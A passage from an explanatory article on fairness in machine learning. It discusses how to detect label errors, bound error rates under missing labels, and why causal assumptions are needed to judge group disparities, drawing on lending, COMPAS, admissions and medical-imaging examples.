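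Under stronger assumptions, enforcing a fairness criterion can fully repair the model. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that enforcing equal detection rates on faulty data can recover the best classifier for the true data, even when many of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing or mislabelled. The proof requires equal true prevalence, equally accurate best classifiers in both groups, limits on label noise, and unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) tests a version of this result on simulated data, enforcing equal error rates. Even simple models needed a lot of data to recover from missing positives, and on smaller datasets with mild bias the repair was no better than doing nothing. If true prevalence differs between groups, the best classifier generally has unequal error rates,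 so the repair cannot find it. A developer who uses such a repair on group B's records is therefore assuming that the difference in fraud rates is not real.

### Rechecking labels

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, look for wrong labels by estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's mistakes on test cases. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, they relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. Their method picked out almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. In a set of chest X-rays, they relabelled 20% of the patients who had fluid around the lungs as healthy, and the mislabelled images tended to have higher estimated contributions.

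These results depend on two conditions that group B's records don't meet. First, the features must help identify wrong labels. A nine labelled as a four still looks like a nine, but a wrongly recorded fraud with an invalid phone number has the same recorded feature as a real one. Second, the test labels must be correct. The researchers altered only the training labels, so the model's mistakes on the test data were real mistakes. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) points out that the problem is undetectable if the test labels contain the same systematic errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar limit for measures based on disagreement between a model and its annotations. These measures can show which group has more suspect labels, but they become less sensitive when the model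 has learned the errors or when the groups really differ. The paper therefore treats them as warning signs rather than estimates of the error rate, and uses a small set of clean labels for confirmation.

A random recheck by people is more reliable, and it can be small. If 100 of group B's 200 recorded frauds were actually honest, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones would all turn out to be real frauds is about one in three million. Twenty investigations would therefore be enough to distinguish the two histories in the table at the start of this section. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more investigations. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small labelled sample with a much larger unlabelled one to estimate the gaps between groups more precisely.

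Rechecking doesn't help if the label measures the wrong thing. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial tool that used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. Even if the cost records were accurate, the tool would underestimate the needs of patients with poor access to care. Only someone who knows how the label was produced can spot this. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* therefore sets out consensus recommendations that dataset makers record who chose the labels and how they produced them, and flag labels that rely on personal judgement or a stand-in.

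### Accepting some flagged cases at random

Where nobody can recheck a rejected application, the bank can instead accept a few flagged applications at random, but some will be fraudulent. In the invented example from the first section, about 11% of flagged applications were fraudulent. If the bank opened 400 randomly chosen flagged accounts, it could estimate that share to within about three percentage points, but it would let in about 43 fraudsters. To estimate the share separately for two groups with the same precision, it would have to open about twice as many accounts and would let in about twice as many fraudsters.

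The sample also improves later training data. If the bank accepts one flagged application in 20, each accepted one represents 20, so the bank can give it 20 times the weight when training the next model and no longer needs to label rejected applications as frauds. The choice must be random, because if staff pick the flagged applications that look safest, the sample will make the flags seem less accurate than they are.

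Revelas and colleagues examined the corresponding choice for insurers. An insurer that investigates only the claims its model rates most suspicious may never discover that the model is wrong about the rest. They propose selecting claims at random, each with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, this strategy learned the true relationship between claims and fraud, while always investigating the most suspicious claims could fail to. They have not proved that the strategy works in general. Valdrighi and colleagues built a lending algorithm that gains from accepting a wider range of applicants, because the outcomes of those it accepts improve its predictions for those it rejects. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair and profitable as a version given every true label.

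D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that leaves the decisions to people. An organisation randomly chooses which cases its staff decide with an AI's advice and which without. It can then measure exactly how the advice changes the quality of the decisions, even though some outcomes remain unseen. How well the AI would do alone can't be measured exactly, because it might accept people whom the staff rejected. If such people are 5% of applicants and both kinds of mistake count equally, then with data from one group of staff, the organisation can only narrow the difference between the AI's error rate and the staff's to a range 10 percentage points wide.

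### Bounds under stated assumptions

When neither rechecks nor random acceptance are possible, an analyst can state how large the label errors might be and work out the range of results. Suppose the only possible errors in group B are honest applications recorded as fraud. The false positive rate of the phone check then depends on how many there are and which applicants they affect:

| Assumption about group B's 200 recorded frauds | Possible false positive rate |
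| --- | --- |
| At most 10% are honest | 9.8% to 12.2% |
| At most 50% are honest | 9.5% to 20% |
| Any number may be honest | 9.5% to 25% |

Fogliato and colleagues derive formulas of this kind and apply them to COMPAS. They assume that the records for black defendants are correct, but that some white defendants reoffended without being caught. If these hidden reoffenders make up 12% of white defendants, both groups have the same true reoffending rate. The actual false positive rate for white defendants, recorded as 23%, could then be between 4% and 29%, and their actual false negative rate, recorded as 48%, between 37% and 60%. For most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the gaps in error rates between black and white defendants are larger than in the records, and no distribution removes both gaps. This weakens the common argument that COMPAS's unequal error rates result only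 from different reoffending rates.

Similar bounds work for selective labels. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) assumes a limit on how far the outcomes of people without a loan could have differed from those of borrowers with the same recorded features. Suppose that 5% of borrowers with certain features default and that 40% of applicants with those features got no loan. If the analyst assumes that between 5% and 10% of the applicants without a loan would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants with those features is between 5% and 7%.

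The assumed limits need some justification, which can come from defaults on other loans or from the random assignment of applications to officers. If one officer is more lenient than another, the lenient officer's extra borrowers show how some of the people the strict officer rejects would have behaved. In data from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a credit score seemed more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones when the researchers ignored the missing outcomes. They then calculated how different those outcomes would have to be for the gap to disappear, so readers can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

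Firm conclusions are sometimes possible despite missing labels. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. The data are enough to answer this if accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features would have had the same outcomes had they all been accepted. That assumption fails when loan officers act on impressions they never write down. Even without it, if accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates, the data sometimes show that the current algorithm is not the best available. Liu, Molinari and Velez can then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and keeps selection rates at least as equal, whatever the missing labels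 are.

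## Different causes behind the same statistical pattern

If every label were correct, nobody were missing from the data and the sample were unlimited, a bank or hospital would know the joint distribution of X, Y and Z exactly. It would know how the groups differ but not why, and people often judge a difference by its cause. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this problem with two scenarios that produce identical scores.

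### Two lenders with the same scores

In both scenarios the two groups are the same size, and Z and Y take the values 1 and −1, which keeps the formulas short. For a lender, for example, Y = 1 could mean that an applicant would repay.

In the first scenario, the chance of repayment depends on the group:

P[Y=1|Z] = 1/(1 + e^(−2Z))

This means that 88% of one group would repay, but only 12% of the other. The lender sees two features. One of them, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, reveals the group. The other, F, measures financial activity and is related to the group only through repayment. It equals Y plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given both features, the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2(Z+F))), so the most accurate score is

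R* = Z + F

The lender therefore adds a point for members of one group and deducts one for members of the other, which Hardt and colleagues liken to "profiling".

In the second scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, W:

P[Y=1|W] = 1/(1 + e^(−2W))

Wealth follows a bell curve centred on 2 for 88% of people in the group with Z = 1, and one centred on −2 for 88% of people in the other group. For the remaining 12% of each group, the curve is centred on 0. The most accurate score is now R* = W, and knowing an applicant's group would not improve it.

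The two versions of R* have the same distribution. In the first scenario, R* equals Z + Y + noise, so among people with Z = 1 it is centred on 2 for the 88% who would repay and on 0 for the others. This is the same mixture as for wealth. In both scenarios, someone with score R* repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)), whatever their group. The joint distribution of label, group and score is therefore identical.

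A lender who wants equal error rates can use R̃ = R* − Z instead, which Hardt and colleagues prove is the best such score in both scenarios. If the lender accepts everyone with a score above 0, the results are:

| | Group with Z = 1 | Group with Z = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, accepted using R* | 98% | 50% |
| Would default, accepted using R* | 50% | 2% |
| Would repay, accepted using R̃ | 84% | 84% |
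| Would default, accepted using R̃ | 16% | 16% |

The correction lowers the share of correct decisions from 92% to 84% in both scenarios. In the first, the lender stops using group membership, because R̃ is just F. In the second, R̃ is W − Z, so the lender starts using group membership and gives different scores to applicants from different groups who are equally rich and equally likely to repay.

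Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the label, the group and the score or prediction. All three families of fairness criteria are oblivious, so R* either satisfies a given criterion in both scenarios or fails it in both.

The taxonomy of data bias is not oblivious, because its conditions include the features. If F is the only feature, the data has only prevalence disparity. If W is the only feature, the data also has a class-conditional difference, because the wealth of people who would repay is centred on 2 in one group and 0 in the other. The taxonomy would therefore classify these two datasets differently, so a stronger argument is needed to show that it cannot identify causes.

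### Adding the features

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two causal histories produce the same joint distribution of the group, the label, both features and the scores. The dataset contains both features, with W = F + Z for every applicant. In the first history, the group affects wealth (W), wealth determines the chance of repayment, and F is calculated as W − Z. In the second, the group affects repayment, repayment affects F, and W is calculated as F + Z.

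Their theorem uses a *resolving variable*, one that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows "unresolved discrimination" if the attribute influences it along a path with no resolving variable. Suppose we accept differences in wealth as a legitimate reason for different scores. In the first history, the lender computes the best score from wealth, so all of the group's influence on the score passes through a resolving variable. In the second, the lender can compute the same score from F and the group, bypassing wealth. No test based on the joint distribution can distinguish the two histories.

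In the first history, repayment is independent of the group once we know wealth. In the second, F is independent of the group once we know repayment. Both independences hold in the data only because the numbers were chosen to fit exactly. Methods for inferring causes from data often assume *faithfulness*, which rules out such numerical coincidences. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. That is reasonable for a score, which is an exact formula, but less so for wealth and repayment.

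Other examples need no coincidence. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Two possible graphs for a dataset, with the corresponding ways to write its distribution, are:

Z→X, Z→Y, X→Y: P[X,Y,Z] = P[Z] · P[X|Z] · P[Y|X,Z]

Z→X, Z→Y, Y→X: P[X,Y,Z] = P[Z] · P[Y|Z] · P[X|Y,Z]

The feature affects the outcome in the first graph, and the outcome affects the feature in the second. The formulas apply the multiplication rule described earlier in two orders, feature first and label first. Every joint distribution can be written both ways, so both graphs fit any dataset equally well.

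High blood pressure and kidney disease can each cause the other, which makes them a realistic example. In the invented counts below, X = 1 means high blood pressure and Y = 1 means kidney disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney disease, high blood pressure | 80 | 160 |
| Kidney disease, normal blood pressure | 20 | 40 |
| No kidney disease, high blood pressure | 90 | 240 |
| No kidney disease, normal blood pressure | 810 | 560 |
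| Prevalence of kidney disease | 10% | 20% |
| Prevalence if everyone had normal blood pressure, first graph | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Prevalence if everyone had normal blood pressure, second graph | 10% | 20% |

The data have both prevalence disparity and a class-conditional difference, whichever graph is right. A hospital can predict who has kidney disease among similar patients without knowing the direction of the arrow, but a health service that wants to narrow the gap between the groups needs to know it. Preventing high blood pressure would cut the gap from 10 percentage points to about 4 if the first graph is right, and would have no effect on it if the second is. A third possibility is that something unrecorded, such as diet, causes both conditions. More records of the same kind would not settle the question, but a clinical trial could, and measurements taken years before anyone fell ill would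 help.

### A gap in college admissions

The best-known example in this literature comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues recount that women had applied more often to competitive departments. Within departments, the university admitted women at a slightly higher rate than men.

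Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a simplified version with two departments. Men are λ more likely than women to apply to the sciences, applicants to the sciences are β more likely to be admitted, and the university gives men a direct advantage of α. The gap in admission rates is then

α + λβ

In one account, λ is 0.2, β is 0.7 and α is 0, so the university ignores gender and the gap is 14 percentage points. In another account, the department makes no difference and α is 0.14, so the gap is again 14 points but comes entirely from direct discrimination. Someone who knows only the size of the gap can't tell which account is right.

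The university's full records could settle this dispute. With the numbers that Plečko and Bareinboim chose, the first account implies that the university admits 45% of women and 59% of men, and the second implies 10% and 24%. The accounts also imply different admission rates within departments. The example is therefore a stronger argument against relying on one summary figure than against the taxonomy, which can include the department among the features.

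### Three causes of bias in medical images

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) propose sorting data bias by cause. They assume that a disease produces visible signs in a medical image and that someone then records a label for it. Under the earlier definition of unbiased data, signs of the patient's group should not improve a prediction of the label based on the signs of disease. This condition can fail in three main ways, and for each the researchers give one example that seems legitimate and another that seems unfair.

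| Disparity | What the group affects | Legitimate example | Unfair example | Closest statistical condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Race affects who can get to a skin clinic | Prevalence disparity |
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some clinics refer patients for ultrasound later than others | Class-conditional difference |
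| Annotation | How patients with the same disease are labelled | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software labels reports less accurately in some languages | Noisy labels |

The last column is only a rough match, partly because the causal scheme refers to the true disease, while prevalence disparity and class-conditional difference refer to the recorded label. One cause can therefore satisfy three of the statistical conditions. Suppose 20% of each group is ill, but doctors record half of group B's ill patients as healthy. This annotation disparity lowers group B's recorded prevalence to 10%, which creates a prevalence disparity in the records. It also creates a class-conditional difference, because 10 of every 90 patients recorded as healthy in group B have visible signs of disease.

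A dataset can also have a class-conditional difference even when it is unbiased under the causal scheme. A healthy man's chest X-ray differs from a healthy woman's, so P[X|Y] differs from P[X|Y,Z] even if sex is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Under the 2022 taxonomy, almost any collection of medical images that reveal the patient's group therefore counts as biased.

The match is worse when the features cause the label. In the lending scenario based on wealth, the only underlying difference is that one group is richer, but the data have both prevalence disparity and a class-conditional difference. It would also be odd to describe wealth as the way repayment "presents". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme mainly suits tasks where the condition causes the image. Tasks such as outlining an organ on a scan may need a different graph, because the annotator produces the label from the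 image.

These causes also need different remedies. If healthy people in one group rarely reach a clinic, the hospital can recruit more of them or give more weight to those it already has. If the labels follow different standards, it may have to relabel the images. If one group is scanned later in the disease, neither remedy gives the model examples of how the early disease looks in that group, and Jones and colleagues know of no general solution except to collect better data.

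### "No fair lunch"

The title *No Fair Lunch* alludes to the "no free lunch" theorems, which are roughly the result that no method is best for every problem. Jones and colleagues treat a fair model as one that would perform as well as possible on a hypothetical dataset without the unfair causal paths. But they argue that we can construct opposing causal accounts that fit any real dataset equally well, and that a method that is right under one may be wrong under another. Every method for measuring or reducing bias therefore depends on causal assumptions, and on ethical assumptions about which paths should remain.

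In case (ii) from the earlier sections, let X = 1 mean a suspicious skin lesion and Y = 1 a cancer. Among recorded patients with a suspicious lesion, 47% of those in group A and 67% of those in group B have cancer. If cancer really is more common in group B, 67% is the right estimate for its members. But if the rate is higher only because many healthy people in group B never reached the clinic, as in the earlier example of missing applications, the right estimate would be 47% once everyone has access.

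A model that uses group membership gives 67%, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. A model that cannot distinguish the groups gives everyone 59%, which is wrong for group B in both cases. To get the right answer in the second case, someone has to know about the missing patients and correct for them.

The argument is convincing against any claim that a method works for all kinds of bias. Some causal accounts can still be more plausible than others, since doctors often know a good deal about who gets referred and how labels are made. Jones and colleagues accept that a standard set of methods might be possible in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear, but they consider medical imaging too varied for that.

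### Removing information about the group

One popular remedy is *fair representation learning*. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to make a prediction. Fair representation learning trains the network to make this representation independent of the protected attribute while keeping as much other information as possible.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* gives a proof that this remedy is futile when the aim is accurate prediction and the test data have the same distribution as the training data. Let R₁ be the representation from ordinary training and R₂ the one without group information. The method is *effective* if, in the training data,

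I(Z;R₁) > I(Z;R₂) = 0

so that it removes information about the group that ordinary training would have kept. It is *harmless* if, in the test data,

I(Y;R₂) = I(Y;X)

so that the representation still contains everything the image reveals about the label.

The proof assumes that ordinary training uses every feature that helps predict the label and no others. If the method is effective, the signs of group membership must have been useful in the training data, since the model would not have used them otherwise, and if it is also harmless, they must be useless in the test data. The method can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the two datasets have different distributions.

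The proof assumes without justification that a model that ignores the signs of group membership contains no information about the group. The signs of disease may also differ between groups, just as wealth does in the lending scenario. The conclusion still holds, and a shorter argument shows why. If R₂ keeps everything that X reveals about Y, then the best score, P[Y=1|X], can be computed from R₂ alone. Since R₂ is independent of the group, the score must be too. A model that had learned only this score would therefore have contained no group information to remove.

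The result assumes unlimited data. The paper acknowledges that with a small sample, the restriction might help by keeping the model from learning irrelevant patterns. The proof also doesn't quantify the loss of accuracy, and it is no objection for someone who values equal selection rates in themselves and accepts that loss.

The experiments used the eleven combinations of image collection and protected attribute for which Jones and Glocker report group predictability. When training and test data came from the same source, removing group information lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. Accuracy fell most where group membership was hardest to predict from the images. The researchers suspect that signs of disease and signs of group membership are harder to separate in such images.

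They then altered the training data and tested the models on unaltered images. For half of one group's positives, they blurred the image, deleted the record or changed the label to negative. These changes imitate presentation, prevalence and annotation disparities, respectively. Removing group information improved accuracy for the affected group only when the images were blurred and group predictability was high. With low group predictability, it made predictions worse.

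These findings partly contradict *No Fair Lunch*, by several of the same researchers, which suggested fair representation learning as a possible remedy for unfair prevalence disparities and said hidden presentation disparities might cause some of its failures. In the skin cancer example, hiding the group blends two estimates without correcting either, which may explain why the method does little for prevalence disparities. However, the experiments treat the unaltered datasets as unbiased, which real hospital data rarely are, and blurring is only one way for a disease to look different. The type of image may also explain part of the pattern, as in Jones and Glocker's experiment with wrong labels.

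### The case for statistical criteria

The statistical approach is still useful despite these limits. In both of Hardt and colleagues' scenarios, the lender accepts 98% of reliable borrowers in one group and 50% in the other, even though the causes differ. As long as the population stays the same, the joint distribution is enough to calculate any classifier's error rates for each group, including how often it wrongly rejects people, without a causal graph. The fraud experiments also confirmed predictions from the 2022 taxonomy, for example that withholding the protected attribute would balance error rates when only prevalence differed.

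Hardt and colleagues add that many scoring systems are trade secrets, so outsiders can often obtain only the scores, outcomes and group memberships. Even when the features are available, they argue, going further requires subjective interpretation or assumptions about what causes what.

Their study of American credit scores shows how much an analyst can do with so little information. They used about 300,000 scores from 2003 and knew only how the scores were distributed in each of four racial groups and how often people with each score defaulted. They imagined a lender that profits from a loan if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated how much of the maximum profit it would keep under different rules:

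| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| Same cutoff for every group | 99.3% |
| Equal acceptance among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones when everyone faced the same cutoff. This finding is useful to a regulator, even though the data do not show why the scores worked less well for black applicants. Hardt and colleagues see comparing error rates as a way to find possible problems for someone who knows the field to investigate. They do not claim that the comparison proves a system fair or unfair.

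### What causal methods must assume

Inferring the cause of a gap requires assumptions that the data cannot fully check. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observational data almost never determine what would have happened to people under different circumstances. Their own method only requires the analyst to sort the other variables into those that the protected attribute may affect and those that it does not, rather than specify a full causal graph. But in its basic form, it also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both an intermediate variable and the outcome.

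That assumption can easily fail in college admissions. Suppose a science department admits 90% of well-prepared men and 50% of other men, but only 80% of well-prepared women and 40% of other women. Suppose also that women who doubt their preparation tend to apply elsewhere, so three-quarters of the department's female applicants are well prepared, compared with half of its male applicants. The department then admits 70% of each group. If nobody records preparation, an analyst who assumes there are no hidden factors will conclude that the department treats men and women alike, even though women are 10 percentage points less likely to get in than equally prepared men.

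Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on a valid causal graph, and they did not test any of their methods in experiments. They also point out that it is hard to say what it would mean to change someone's race or gender while keeping the rest of their life the same. They therefore suggest studying the effects of proxies, such as a name or the language spoken at home, which are easier to imagine changing.

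But the effect of a proxy can be hard to measure too. Suppose that speaking a minority language at home lowers a test score by 5 points, and that belonging to the minority lowers it by another 10 because of worse schools. If the minority and majority are equally large and 90% of each speak their own group's language at home, minority-language speakers score 13 points lower on average. An employer who added 13 points to each of their scores to remove the effect of language would add 8 too many.

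Kilbertus (2021) warns in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that a classifier that is fair according to its causal graph will be unfair in use if the graph is wrong. The thesis gives tools for calculating how unfair the classifier could become if hidden factors had a given strength. The calculation resembles the bounds on label error in the previous section.

Causal analysis is therefore most useful when there is good evidence about how the data arose. Without it, a causal graph may be only a precisely stated guess, though writing the guess down lets others challenge it.

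### Dependence and injustice

Even the correct causal graph would not settle whether a difference is unjust. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to the same graph. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to a decision unless it passes through an acceptable reason, while someone more lenient accepts every path unless it passes through a suspect proxy. The graph does not determine which attitude is right or which variables count as acceptable reasons. In the Berkeley case, for example, one person may regard the choice of department as the applicant's own, while another may point out that social pressure steers women away from the sciences.

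US law makes similar distinctions, as Plečko and Bareinboim explain. *Disparate treatment* means that a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group and everything else had been the same. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer may be able to defend such a rule as necessary for the business. Causal analysis can help a court find out how a rule produces a gap, but judges and legislators decide what counts as necessary.

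Jones and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a path is probably unfair if we would not expect it to exist in an unbiased setting where the model will be used. This works well for a labelling error that a hospital has since corrected, but less well for lasting injustices, because we first have to decide what an unbiased setting would look like. Unequal access to healthcare may persist for decades, and a model may be accurate because it assumes this will continue. The researchers recognise the difficulty and recommend consulting a medical ethicist.

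Equal rates between groups do not prove justice either. The science department in the example above admits men and women at the same rate because it holds women to a higher standard. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, therefore examines why differences between groups should concern us and which groups should count.

The lending scenario based on wealth shows why we cannot answer those questions with statistics. Suppose the groups are people over and under 40, and the older group is richer because its members have had longer to save. Many people would see nothing wrong with a lender that considers wealth. Now suppose the groups are racial, and one is poorer because the law once barred its members from owning property. The joint distribution could be the same, and so could the graph, with arrows from group to wealth and from wealth to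 repayment. But in the second case the lender's accurate scores pass on the effects of an old injustice, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of the cost of correcting it the lender should bear.
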